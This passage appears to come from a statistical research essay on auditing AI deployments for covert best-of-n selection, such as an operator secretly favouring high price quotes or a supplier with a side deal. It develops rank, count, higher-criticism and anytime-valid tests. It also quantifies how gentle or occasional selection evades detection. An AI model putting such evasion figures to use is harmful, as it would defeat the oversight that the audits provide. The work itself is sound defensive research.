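Redrawing also uses computing time more efficiently when the operator wants a high price. An operator that redraws until a quote falls in the top quarter of the honest range needs four draws on average, and the released quote has an average rank of 0.875, compared with 0.80 for the best of four. But the best of ten quotes has a higher average rank, 0.91, with almost the same divergence (1.40 nats, against 1.39 for redrawing). An operator would therefore redraw to save computing power, but use best-of-n to leave as little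 evidence as possible for a given average rank.

Since the number of redraws has no fixed limit, some orders take a long time. For A, 5% of orders need more than about 3,000 draws, and 1% need more than 4,600. A deadline would force the operator to give up on some of these orders, and the best-of-n ceiling would apply again.

Cost is a less reliable limit on n than it seems. Suppose each letter costs two cents to generate and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming supplier A. Another draw is then worth making if A pays more than $20 per recommendation. This is as true of the 5,000th draw as of the first, so the operator has reason to keep drawing until A appears. Selecting on price, by contrast, has quickly diminishing returns. A fifth candidate raises the average rank by 0.033, and a twentieth by only 0.002. An auditor might therefore reasonably assume that an operator selecting on price will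 stop at a modest n, but not that an operator with a side deal will.

An auditor can use response time to calculate a limit on n only if they know how many answers the operator's machines can generate at once. If a letter takes 30 seconds to write and the hospital always gets a reply within five minutes, an operator that writes one letter at a time can draw ten, while one that writes 100 at a time can draw 1,000.

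The operator also doesn't have to finish every letter. If the supplier's name comes within the first 20 tokens of a 400-token letter, the operator can abandon any letter that names someone else and generate almost 20 times as many candidates with the same compute. Beirami and colleagues cite a technique called speculative rejection as one way to speed up best-of-n. The auditor should base the limit on the compute needed to generate enough of a candidate to judge it, which may be far less than a complete answer requires.

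### Finding the honest probability

The ceiling is only as accurate as the auditor's estimate of p. If the honest model recommends A twice in 1,000 answers but the auditor believes it does so only once, an honest operator will look like one that picks from two candidates.

The obvious way to estimate an outcome's probability is to draw honest answers and count how often it appears. This works for common outcomes, but rare ones require many draws. If an outcome appears ten times in 10,000 draws, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, nearly a fourfold range. If it never appears in 10,000 draws, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3 in 10,000. Getting ten examples of a one-in-a-million outcome takes about ten million draws.

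An auditor who holds the weights can do better with importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues use. They alter a copy of the model so that it produces the rare outcome often, draw answers from the copy, and correct for the alteration. Each answer with the outcome gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered copy. The average weight, counting zero for all other answers, estimates p. If an altered purchasing agent recommended A half the time and each of those letters had a weight of 0.002, the estimate would be 0.5 × 0.002, or 1 in 1,000.

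Angell and colleagues' method, which samples from an altered copy of the model, matched the results of simple counting in their tests with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The copy must be able to produce every kind of answer that counts as the outcome. For example, if the outcome is a letter recommending A, and the copy very rarely writes one kind of letter that the original model would use to do so, the estimate will usually be too low. To reduce this risk, Angell and colleagues can mix the original model's token probabilities into the copy's.

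Small changes in a prompt's wording can shift the estimate of p by more than the sampling error. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the models. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for one of the paraphrases. An operator selecting from ten candidates could raise the original probability to at most about one in 100,000, a far smaller increase than the paraphrase produced. The auditor therefore has to estimate p for the exact prompts that produced the released outputs.

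This is a problem for orders the hospital hasn't placed yet, because a few of them may give A a much higher probability than any order the auditor has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such extremes. They measure the probability of a behaviour on each test prompt and convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest prompts, the score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a larger number of prompts.

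In an invented example, the agent hardly ever recommends supplier D. Its probability of recommending D is at least 0.012% on one order in 100, and at least 0.12% on one in 1,000. The corresponding scores are −2.2 and −1.9, so the highest score rises by 0.3 when the number of orders grows tenfold. If this trend continues, the probability will reach 0.7% on one order in 10,000 and 2.5% on one in 100,000. On that last order, an operator with ten candidates could raise it to 23%.

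Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than drawing many answers. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

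They also ran a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing at least 100 answers per prompt and checking for a keyword. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, but the probabilities on these prompts were much higher to begin with. If an estimate of p is off by a factor of ten, the ceiling for a rare outcome is off by about the same factor, which is as large as the entire effect of choosing among ten candidates. An auditor can use such a forecast to decide which kinds of order to examine, but not to support an accusation.

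The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows that the forecasts can be badly wrong when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that appears in real use. For all eleven models tested on real user prompts labeled "toxic", the method underestimated the probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. Underestimates are the dangerous error for an auditor because they make the ceiling too low, which makes an honest operator look guilty.

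Published figures for rare behaviours may also measure something other than p. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often prompts from an artificial distribution make a model write extremely long or repetitive answers. It splits a small probability into a product of larger ones, each the chance of reaching the next level of severity from the previous one, and can produce an estimate with as few as 200 evaluations. But it uses greedy decoding, so all the randomness comes from the prompts. In principle, n answers to the same prompt would be identical, and the operator would have nothing to choose between. A figure of 1 in 1,000 from such a study could mean that one prompt in 1,000 always produces the behaviour and the others never do, in which case selection couldn't raise the rate at all.

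## Testing for selection when the criterion is known

An auditor who knows that the operator earns a commission on price can test for selection using only each quote's rank u among the model's honest quotes for that order. Selecting for high prices makes low ranks rare, and a few orders can be enough to show this. The calculations below assume that the operator selects on every order in the sample.

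### The rank test

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each of the m released quotes, the auditor runs the reference model many times on the same prompt with the declared settings.
2. The auditor finds the released quote's rank u among these reference quotes.
3. The auditor computes −ln u for each order and adds up the results.
4. If the total is too small, the auditor accuses the operator.

The higher a quote's rank u, the smaller −ln u is. A quote contributes 0.11 at rank 0.9, 0.69 at the median and 2.3 at rank 0.1. Under honest sampling, −ln u exceeds t when u is below e^(−t), which happens with probability e^(−t), so −ln u has an exponential distribution with mean 1. When the operator releases the highest of n quotes, the probability falls to e^(−nt), which gives an exponential distribution with mean 1/n. The total therefore averages m for an honest operator and m/n for a selecting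 one.

Suppose seven released quotes have ranks of 0.62, 0.91, 0.85, 0.97, 0.74, 0.88 and 0.93. No single rank is remarkable, but their negative natural logs sum to 1.27. For seven honest quotes, that sum would average 7, and it would be this low in about one in 2,900 audits of an honest operator.

The seven orders can be for different goods, such as gloves and scanners. Each rank compares a quote only with other quotes for the same order, so under honest sampling every rank has the same uniform distribution, however much prices differ between orders. The auditor needs only one released answer per order, which is all the hospital gets. If the agent's prompt includes its earlier letters, the auditor includes them in the reference runs too, and the ranks remain independent under honest sampling.

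An operator that has openly declared best-of-four needs a different baseline, an average of 1/4 per quote instead of 1.

### Why no other test does better

The likelihood ratio of a single quote is n·u^(n−1). For m independent quotes the ratios multiply:

likelihood ratio = nᵐ · e^(−(n−1)·T), where T is the sum of −ln u

The likelihood ratio depends on the quotes only through T and rises as T falls, so accusing when T is small is the same as accusing when the ratio is large. For the seven quotes above, the observed ranks are about 370 times as likely under best-of-four as under honest sampling.

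Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that if an auditor accuses whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds some value c, no other rule with the same false-alarm rate has higher power. Switching to a rival rule with the same false-alarm rate means dropping some accusations and adding others. The dropped cases are more than c times as likely under selection as under honest sampling, while the added cases are at most c times as likely. Since the two groups are equally likely under honest sampling, the rival rule loses at least as much power as it gains.

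The cut-off for T depends only on m and the false-alarm rate, so the auditor doesn't need to know n. The test is uniformly most powerful, meaning that the same rule is the most powerful whether the selector chose from two candidates or a thousand.

Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, prove which method of combining independent p-values is best against which alternative. A p-value is the chance that honest sampling would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed, which is 1 − u when testing for high quotes. Against the alternative that best-of-n produces, the best method is again T, a sum that Karl Pearson proposed in 1933. Ronald Fisher's better-known method adds up ln(1 − u) instead and reacts mostly to a few extremely high quotes.

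Fisher's method is poorly suited to this problem. Best-of-n can make a top quote at most n times as likely, but it almost eliminates low ones, so most of the information is at the low end. To detect selection from two candidates with 5% false alarms and 95% power, Fisher's method needs about 49 quotes, averaging the ranks needs about 28, and T needs 23. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy found a similar pattern in 100,000 simulations with a different kind of data. When the test statistics were smaller than expected, Pearson's method was clearly the best, Fisher's performed poorly, and a method that uses only the most extreme p-value could hardly detect anything.

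If the auditor suspects that the operator draws more candidates for large orders, weighting the quotes improves the test. In the likelihood ratio, an order with n candidates has a weight of n − 1, so an order with five candidates counts four times as much as an order with two.

### How many quotes the auditor needs

Twice a sum of m independent exponential variables with mean 1 follows the chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. For an honest operator, 2T follows this distribution, and for one that releases the highest of n, 2nT does.

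Three quotes give six degrees of freedom, for which the University of South Carolina's *Upper tail probabilities of chi-squared distributions* lists a 5th percentile of 1.635 and a 95th percentile of 12.592. An auditor who accepts 5% false alarms therefore accuses when T is below 1.635/2, or 0.82. With ten candidates, T falls below 12.592/20, or 0.63, in 95% of audits. This is under the 0.82 threshold, so three quotes are enough. In general, m quotes are enough when the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th is at most n. Two quotes are not enough for ten candidates, because the percentiles are then 0.711 and 9.488, a ratio of 13.3.

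The table gives the smallest number of quotes for which the test has at least 95% power.

| Candidates n | Quotes needed at 5% false alarms | Accuse if T is below | Quotes needed at one false alarm in a million | Accuse if T is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 15.72 | 96 | 56.4 |
| 4 | 7 | 3.29 | 28 | 9.57 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.82 | 12 | 1.94 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.051 | 5 | 0.169 |

If an operator releases the best of 100 candidates, there is a 99.4% chance that the quote ranks above 0.95, and one such quote is enough for an accusation at the 5% level. But an honest operator also releases such a quote on one order in 20, so an auditor who tested 1,000 honest operators would accuse about 50 of them. That false alarm rate is tolerable for deciding whom to look at more closely, but not for cancelling contracts. Reducing it to one in a million takes only about four times as many quotes.

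An operator who expects an audit can earn more by selecting gently, because the test catches aggressive selection much sooner. Suppose the honest quotes for each order follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $500. Picking the higher of two quotes raises the average price by $282, and picking the highest of ten raises it by $769. The test catches the first operator after 23 orders, when the hospital has overpaid by about $6,500, and the second after three orders, when it has overpaid by about $2,300. If the test allows only one false alarm in a million, the overpayments are about $27,000 and $9,200.

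### Estimating the number of candidates

The same total, T, gives an estimate of n. Since −ln u averages 1/n, the estimate is m/T, which is also the value of n that makes the observed ranks most likely. For the seven quotes, it is 7/1.27, or 5.5.

Seven quotes give only a rough estimate of n. 2nT has a known chi-squared distribution, so dividing that distribution's 2.5% and 97.5% points by 2T gives an exact 95% confidence interval for n, here 2.2 to 10.3. The auditor can be confident that selection took place but can't tell whether the operator drew three candidates or ten. With 100 quotes and an estimate of 4, the interval would be 3.3 to 4.8. The relative error is roughly 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many quotes. The estimate also tends to be slightly high in small samples, and using (m−1)/T corrects this.

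The estimate assumes that the operator releases the highest of a fixed number of quotes. An operator that instead redraws until a quote falls in the top quarter of the honest range draws four quotes on average, but m/T would settle at about 7.3 because it never releases a quote from the lower three quarters. An auditor with enough orders can check the assumption by raising each rank to the power of the estimated n. If the operator really uses best-of-n, the results should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

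An estimate well below 1 means that the released quotes are too low, so it is not evidence of selection for high prices. The operator might be selecting low quotes, or the auditor might have the wrong reference model.

### KL divergence as evidence per quote

The evidence from a quote is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Under selection, this evidence averages to the KL divergence, which is exactly ln n − (n−1)/n nats per quote for a continuous score such as price.

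Stein's lemma connects this average to error rates. It says that if the auditor keeps the chance of missing a selecting operator fixed at any level between 0 and 1, the lowest achievable false-alarm rate shrinks exponentially with the number of outputs, and the KL divergence is the rate of shrinkage:

false-alarm rate ≈ e^(−m · KL)

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I* gives a rule of thumb for the number of quotes needed, which is the natural logarithm of 1/(false-alarm rate) divided by the KL divergence. For one false alarm in a million, the logarithm is 13.8. With four candidates, the KL divergence is 0.636, so detecting selection would take about 22 quotes. With two candidates, it would take about 72.

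The exact answers are 28 and 96. The rule underestimates the number of quotes needed because it uses the average evidence, and an auditor who wants to catch 95% of selecting operators must also catch those whose quotes happen to show unusually little evidence of selection. Volker Strassen derived a correction that grows with √m, and *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing* (Lungu and Kontoyiannis, 2024) gives it with explicit error bounds. For best-of-n, the standard deviation of the evidence from one quote is (n−1)/n. With two candidates, Strassen's formula gives about 103 quotes, which is much closer to the exact 96 than Stein's 72.

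Neither formula is reliable in small samples. In an example by Lungu and Kontoyiannis, 50 yes/no observations come from a source with either a 60% or a 25% chance of "yes". If the test may miss the 60% source at most 1.6% of the time, the lowest possible false-alarm rate is 0.1%. Stein's lemma gives 0.0001%, and Strassen's correction gives 1.1%. When the permitted miss rate is 0.006%, the corrected formula gives 84, although a probability cannot exceed 1. An auditor with a continuous score can avoid both approximations by using the chi-squared values.

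The lemma still helps explain how much selection an operator can do undetected. Any method of selection that moves a continuous score a long way has a large KL divergence, and each order gives the auditor that much evidence. Changing the method doesn't help the operator much. For example, redrawing until a quote is in the top quarter has almost the same divergence as best-of-ten, and the rank test detects either one after three orders.

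It takes fewer quotes to clear an honest operator than to catch one that selects. On honest quotes, the average evidence against best-of-n is KL(honest ‖ best-of-n), which Mroueh gives as n − 1 − ln n. That is 0.31 nats per quote for two candidates, 1.6 for four and 6.7 for ten. Honest operators are quicker to clear because they release low quotes, which best-of-n almost never does. A single quote at the median is 51 times as likely from an honest operator as from one that picks the highest of ten.

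### When the criterion is a yes or no

The operator with a side deal cares only whether a letter names supplier A. With ten candidates per order, selection raises A from 0.1% of answers to 1%. A letter that names A is ten times as likely under selection, but any other letter is 0.991 times as likely, so most released letters carry almost no evidence. The likelihood ratio of a whole set of letters depends only on how many name A, so counting those letters is the most powerful test.

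For a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power, the auditor needs about 630 orders and accuses the operator if at least three letters name A. Over that many orders, a selecting operator releases about six letters naming A on average, and an honest one releases 0.6. If the operator had instead used the ten candidates to select on price, the auditor could have detected it after three orders.

The rank test needs three quotes and the count test needs three appearances of A in a short enough time, and the two numbers match for a reason. When A is rare, the number of orders between appearances is approximately exponentially distributed, and selection shortens the average wait tenfold, just as best-of-ten reduces the average of −ln u tenfold. The difficulty with the count test is that the auditor has to wait for A to appear three times.

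| Candidates n | Supplier A's share of answers | Orders needed at 5% false alarms | Average number of letters naming A by then | Orders needed at one false alarm in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 15,700 | 31 | 56,400 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 2,960 | 12 | 9,320 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 630 | 6 | 1,830 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 30 | 3 | 94 |

For a given n, the number of orders needed to detect selection grows as 1/p, where p is the outcome's probability in honest answers. If A came up once in 10,000 honest answers instead of once in 1,000, catching an operator who picks from ten candidates would take about 6,300 orders. For a one-in-a-million outcome it would take 630,000, more than the hospital will ever place. Whatever p is, the outcome will have happened about six times by then. That may be acceptable for a biased recommendation, but a test that needs several occurrences comes too late if the outcome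 is a letter recommending the wrong dose of a drug.

Stein's lemma is a particularly poor guide to sample size here. The evidence averages 0.014 nats per order, and dividing the logarithm of 20 by this figure gives about 210 orders, a third of the number needed. The evidence comes from letters naming A, which are rare. In 210 orders, a selecting operator would release only about two of them, and often one or none.

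The count also gives a rough estimate of n. If six of 630 letters name A, that share is 9.5 times the honest rate, which suggests about ten candidates per letter, provided that the operator releases a letter naming A whenever one is among the candidates. The 95% confidence interval for n runs from about 3.5 to 21.

### Tied scores

Quotes sometimes tie because an agent may reach the same bundle at the same catalogue price in several draws. If 60% of honest quotes are below $480 and 8% are exactly $480, a released quote of $480 could take any rank from 0.60 to 0.68. The usual remedy is to pick a rank at random from that range, which makes honest ranks uniform again and keeps the false-alarm rate at exactly the level the auditor set. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit for detecting substituted models that breaks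 ties this way.

Ties do reduce the test's power, because selection can't favour one $480 quote over another. The glove order is the extreme case, where selecting from two candidates raises supplier B's share from 50% to 75%. An auditor who counts the letters naming B needs 42 orders to detect this at the usual 5% false-positive rate and 95% power, compared with 23 for a continuous score, also with two candidates.

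With many ties, T is no longer the most powerful statistic, because breaking ties at random adds noise. An auditor who knows the honest probabilities and suspects a particular n can instead multiply the exact likelihood ratios. For a tied quote, this ratio is the average of n·u^(n−1) over the tied range.

When n is unknown, methods designed for coarse data can recover most of the loss. *Optimal Adjustment and Combination of Independent Discrete p-Values* (2025) tested several on sets of 100 p-values, each based on a count out of five, so it could take only six values. The best methods had almost the same power as the most powerful test on the combined counts. Pearson's method was best when the honest probability was 10% and Fisher's when it was 90%. At 50%, all three methods the paper recommends did well.

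### A limited number of reference draws

The auditor has only a finite number, R, of reference quotes to estimate the honest distribution from. Zhu and colleagues compute a quote's rank as the fraction of reference quotes that are lower, which is 0 when none are. Because −ln 0 is infinite, a single quote with rank 0 would clear the operator in the rank test, regardless of the other quotes.

A small change avoids the problem and makes the test exact for any R. If the operator is honest, the released quote and the R reference quotes are R + 1 draws from the same distribution, and the released one is equally likely to be in any position among them. Let b be the number of reference quotes below the released one, t the number tied with it and V a random number between 0 and 1. Then the rank

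u = (b + V·(t+1)) / (R+1)

is exactly uniform under honest sampling. With 100 reference quotes, of which 88 are lower and three tied, u falls somewhere between 0.871 and 0.911. Even ten reference draws per order leave the false-alarm rate correct.

If the total is borderline, an accused operator could fairly object that the outcome depended on V. Fixing the values of V before seeing the quotes prevents the auditor from redrawing them until the result looks bad. A stricter option is to set every V to 0, which gives each quote its lowest possible rank. This can only help the operator, but it somewhat reduces the test's power.

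Too few reference draws also reduce power, because they make the ranks less precise. When selection is between two candidates, 100 reference quotes per order preserve 97.5% of the evidence, or 0.188 nats per quote instead of 0.193. Ten reference quotes preserve 80%, so the auditor would need roughly 29 orders instead of 23.

Heavier selection requires more reference quotes because the released quotes are concentrated near the top of the range. With 100 candidates and 100 reference quotes, the likelihood ratio for any rank is at most 50.5, although the true ratio goes up to 100. With 1,000 reference quotes, the maximum rises to 91. This limit rarely matters because selection this heavy is easy to detect. For 100 candidates and a single released quote, using only 100 reference quotes lowers the power from 99.4% to 97.1%.

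Testing for selection on price takes a modest amount of computation, but the auditor needs more than the operator did. To test 23 orders with 100 reference quotes each, the auditor generates 2,300 letters, while an operator with two candidates per order generated 46.

For supplier A, 100 reference letters give almost no information about any one order, since 90% of such batches contain no letter naming A. The auditor can pool the letters across orders, because the honest count depends mainly on A's average probability over the orders tested. The 63,000 letters from 630 orders would include about 63 that name A, enough to estimate that average to within about 25%. An error in this average matters more than an imprecise rank. If A's honest rate is 2 in 1,000 but the auditor believes it is 1 in 1,000, accusing A after three appearances in 630 orders has a false-alarm rate of 13% instead of 2.6%.

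## Occasional selection and monitoring over time

An operator that selects on only a fraction ε of orders is much harder to catch than one that selects on all of them. If the hospital places 10,000 orders a year and ε is 1%, about 100 inflated quotes are mixed in with 9,900 honest ones, and the auditor doesn't know which are which. The density of the released ranks is then a mixture of the honest density and the best-of-n density:

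1 − ε + ε·n·u^(n−1)

With ten candidates and ε = 1%, even a quote at the top of the honest range is only 1.09 times as likely as under honest sampling.

### How many outputs occasional selection takes to detect

The evidence from one quote is the logarithm of this density. For small ε, it is close to ε·s, where s = n·u^(n−1) − 1. The most powerful test therefore adds up s over all quotes. On honest quotes, s has mean 0 and variance equal to the chi-squared divergence, χ² = (n−1)²/(2n−1). On selected quotes, s has mean χ², so its mean over the whole mixture is εχ².

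After m quotes, occasional selection has raised the total by mεχ² on average, and the total's standard deviation is about √(mχ²). The shift is therefore ε√(mχ²) standard deviations. A normal variable lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time. For 5% false alarms and 95% power, the shift has to be twice that, or 3.29 standard deviations, and squaring gives

m ≈ 10.8 / (ε²χ²)

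At ε = 1%, the auditor needs about 2,200 quotes to catch an operator that picks from 100 candidates, 25,000 for one that picks from ten and 325,000 for one that picks from two. The auditor needed 23 quotes to catch an operator that picked from two candidates on every order.

Halving ε halves the operator's gain per order but quadruples the number of orders the auditor needs, so the operator earns more in total before it is likely to be caught. In the earlier example, picking the higher of two quotes on every order cost the hospital about $6,500 by the time the test had enough data. If the operator did this on only 1% of orders, the hospital would lose about $900,000 by that point, although reaching it would take more than 30 years at 10,000 orders a year.

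The auditor can detect selection with far fewer orders by correctly guessing where the operator selects. Suppose an operator with ten candidates selects on 1% of orders, all of them among the largest tenth. Within that tenth, ε is 10%, so by the formula the auditor needs about 250 large orders, or 2,500 orders in all instead of 25,000. The auditor has to choose this subset before looking at the ranks.

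The formula relies on two approximations that fail when ε·n is not small. It assumes that selection shifts the total without widening its spread, but a few selected quotes with very high scores widen it considerably. With 100 candidates and ε = 1%, allowing for this raises the requirement from 2,200 quotes to about 2,850. With 100 candidates and ε = 10%, the formula gives 22 quotes, which is too few because there is a 10% chance that none of them was selected, leaving nothing for a test to detect. For the error rates used here, the auditor needs at least about 3/ε quotes, however large n is.

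For a rare yes-or-no outcome such as naming supplier A, the release rate depends on the average number of candidates per order. An operator who draws ten candidates on a tenth of orders and one on the rest averages 1.9 per order and releases a letter naming A about 0.19% of the time. To an auditor who counts letters naming A, this looks almost the same as picking from two candidates on every order, which took 15,700 orders to detect.

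Auditors face the same kind of mixture when a provider secretly sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random numbers or strings and count the answers that look unusual for the advertised model. For pairs of models that a pilot study had shown to be distinguishable, their test detected the substitution 85% of the time on average when 30% of requests went to a different model, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores ordinary text instead. With 200 requests, it detects substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings when 10% of requests are substituted.

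These results make selection look easier to detect than it is. Zhang and colleagues find that the number of queries needed grows roughly as 1/ε, not 1/ε², when the pilot finds enough telltale answers. A different model can write things that the advertised model almost never would, so a few substituted answers may be enough to reveal the substitution. Best-of-n can't produce such answers, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely. If an operator picks from two candidates on 10% of orders, the best test on 200 quotes would catch it only about 20% of the time.

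### Higher criticism

To add up s, the auditor must know or guess n. Higher criticism is a test that needs neither n nor ε. The name comes from John Tukey, who told of a researcher pleased to find 11 results significant at the 5% level among 250 tests, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results was itself surprising. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, extended this to every significance level and used the level at which the number was most surprising.

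Suppose ten released quotes have ranks of 0.34, 0.97, 0.08, 0.95, 0.51, 0.98, 0.22, 0.65, 0.96 and 0.43. The test works as follows:

1. Turn each rank into a p-value, 1 − u, and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest p-value, p, with i/m, the share of the quotes that have a p-value this small or smaller. Under honest sampling, the two should be close.
3. Divide the excess by its standard deviation under honest sampling, which gives √m·(i/m − p)/√(p(1−p)).
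4. Take the largest result over the lower half of the list.

| Position i | p-value | Share i/m | Standardised excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 4.20 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 5.08 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

The largest excess is 5.08, at the fourth quote. Four of the ten p-values are 0.05 or less, while an honest operator would average 0.5. An honest operator's largest excess would be this high in about 4% of audits. The rank test from the previous section misses the pattern because the quotes at ranks 0.08 and 0.22 outweigh the four high ones. Its total, T, is 7.2, and an honest operator has a total that low 19% of the time.

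Even under honest sampling, one extremely small p-value can make the maximum enormous. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated the cut-offs, which for 1,000 values are 4.77 at a 5% false-alarm rate and 30.27 at 0.1%. They therefore often recommend ignoring p-values of 1/m or less, which lowers the two cut-offs to 3.17 and 5.03. This only makes sense for long lists. In the example with ten quotes, it would discard all four suspicious ones.

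The table compares the tests at ε = 1%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power. The figures come from the same normal approximation as before. The higher criticism figures use the simulated cut-offs and include only the evidence at the most informative p-value, so they are somewhat too high.

| Candidates n | Sum of s (n known) | Fisher's sum of ln(1 − u) | Rank test T | Higher criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
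| 2 | 325,000 | 433,000 | 433,000 | 980,000 |
| 10 | 25,000 | 29,000 | 134,000 | 70,000 |
| 100 | 2,200 | 6,200 | 110,000 | 6,000 |

T was the best possible test when the operator selected on every order, which almost eliminated low ranks. When 99% of orders are honest, low ranks are common again, and the evidence of selection is in the high ranks. Fisher's method, which was a poor choice in the earlier case, now comes close to the best test for ten candidates.

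Higher criticism beats T when selection is heavy and rare, but it beats Fisher's method only when selection is both extremely heavy and extremely rare. If an operator picks from 1,000 candidates on one order in 1,000, higher criticism needs about 60,000 orders to detect the selection, and Fisher's method needs about 257,000. When an operator picks from two candidates, higher criticism is the worst of the four tests.

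Donoho and Jin prove a result of this kind for normally distributed values, a few of which have been shifted upwards. If the shifted fraction shrinks faster than 1/√m and the shift is not too large, Fisher's method fails, even with unlimited data. Higher criticism still works wherever the likelihood-ratio test would, and unlike that test, it doesn't require the fraction and the size of the shift to be known. In one simulation, they shifted 1,000 of a million values by about two standard deviations, and higher criticism separated the altered samples from the unaltered ones.

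Cai and Wu (2018), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, extended the theory to altered values with almost any distribution. They showed that what can be detected depends on how large the likelihood ratio becomes at extreme values, and that higher criticism reaches the detection limit even when the fraction of altered values and their distribution are unknown. Their proof assumes that honest values follow a normal distribution, which an auditor can ensure by converting uniform ranks into normal values without losing information.

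The optimality result assumes that the likelihood ratio at extreme values keeps growing with the sample size m, but under best-of-n this ratio never exceeds n. If n stays fixed while m grows, no test can detect selection when the fraction of selected outputs shrinks faster than 1/√m, and higher criticism has no advantage. The theorem is therefore a good reason to use higher criticism against an operator that might be drawing hundreds or thousands of candidates, but not against one that draws two.

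A similar limit applies to watermarks, which are statistical signals that a provider hides in a model's text. Human editing leaves the signal in only some of the words. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) finds that a test closely related to higher criticism adapts when the fraction of words that still carry the signal is unknown, while tests based on sums do not. If the model's next word stays fairly unpredictable, the smallest detectable fraction is again about 1/√m.

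### Checking after every order

All these tests fix the number of quotes in advance, but a hospital that suspects its operator will want to check after every order. Repeating an ordinary test this way increases the risk of a false accusation. If the auditor applies the rank test at the 5% level after each order, the chance of having accused an honest operator is 5% after one order, 8.6% after two and about 19% after ten. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that someone who keeps checking a p-value indefinitely is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

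Statisticians have warned about this since the 1940s, with little success. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite an anonymous survey in which 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. The paper's solution is the e-process, a measure of evidence that stays valid however often anyone checks it.

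The simplest e-process is a running product of likelihood ratios. The auditor starts with 1, multiplies by n·u^(n−1) after each quote, where u is the quote's rank, and accuses the operator once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the chosen false-alarm rate. The seven quotes from the previous section had ranks of 0.62, 0.91, 0.85, 0.97, 0.74, 0.88 and 0.93. With n = 4, the product after each quote is 0.95, 2.9, 7.1, 26, 42, 114 and 366. At α = 1%, the threshold is 100, so the auditor can stop after the sixth quote.

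Ramdas and colleagues explain the method as a bet. The auditor stakes one dollar against the claim that the operator is honest and reinvests everything after each quote. Under honest sampling, each factor averages exactly 1, so the bets are fair and the auditor's expected wealth remains one dollar whenever the auditor stops. With an honest operator, the wealth can therefore reach $100 at most 1% of the time, because otherwise an auditor who stopped at $100 would have more than one dollar on average. This 1% limit, which follows from Ville's inequality, applies to all the checks combined.

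When the operator does select, the logarithm of the product grows with each quote by the KL divergence on average, so the average wait for an alarm is about ln(1/α) divided by that divergence. At α = 1%, this is about 24 quotes for two candidates, 7 for four and between 3 and 4 for ten. The true averages are slightly higher because the product usually overshoots its target. For two candidates, a rank test with the same false-alarm rate and 95% power would need 35 quotes, so continuous checking is faster on average. But the wait varies, and for two candidates roughly one in 20 will last 50 quotes or more.

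The auditor usually has only a limited number of reference quotes for each order. *SLICE* (Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron, 2026) shows how to keep the false-alarm guarantee exact even so. The auditor draws K fresh reference quotes and gives every quote a positive score. The factor is the released quote's score divided by the average score of all K + 1 quotes. If the operator is honest, the released quote is interchangeable with the others, so the factor averages 1 under any scoring rule the auditor chose before seeing the quotes.

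A better score makes the evidence grow faster, and the best score is the likelihood ratio. With that score, using only K references loses at most ln(1 + χ²/(K+1)) nats per quote. For ten candidates and 100 references, the loss is at most 0.04 out of 1.40 nats. Cortinovis and colleagues tried the method in a partly simulated audit, with real replies, of a service that routes requests between language models. Their confidence intervals for the routing stayed valid under continuous monitoring, but intervals designed for a fixed sample size did not.

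### Betting without knowing n or ε

An auditor who guesses n wrong can lose the bet. If the auditor bets on n′ candidates and the operator uses n, the logarithm of the product changes by an average of ln n′ − (n′−1)/n per quote. An auditor who bets on two candidates when the operator uses ten still gains 0.59 nats per quote. One who bets on four when the operator uses two loses 0.11 nats per quote and will probably never detect the selection.

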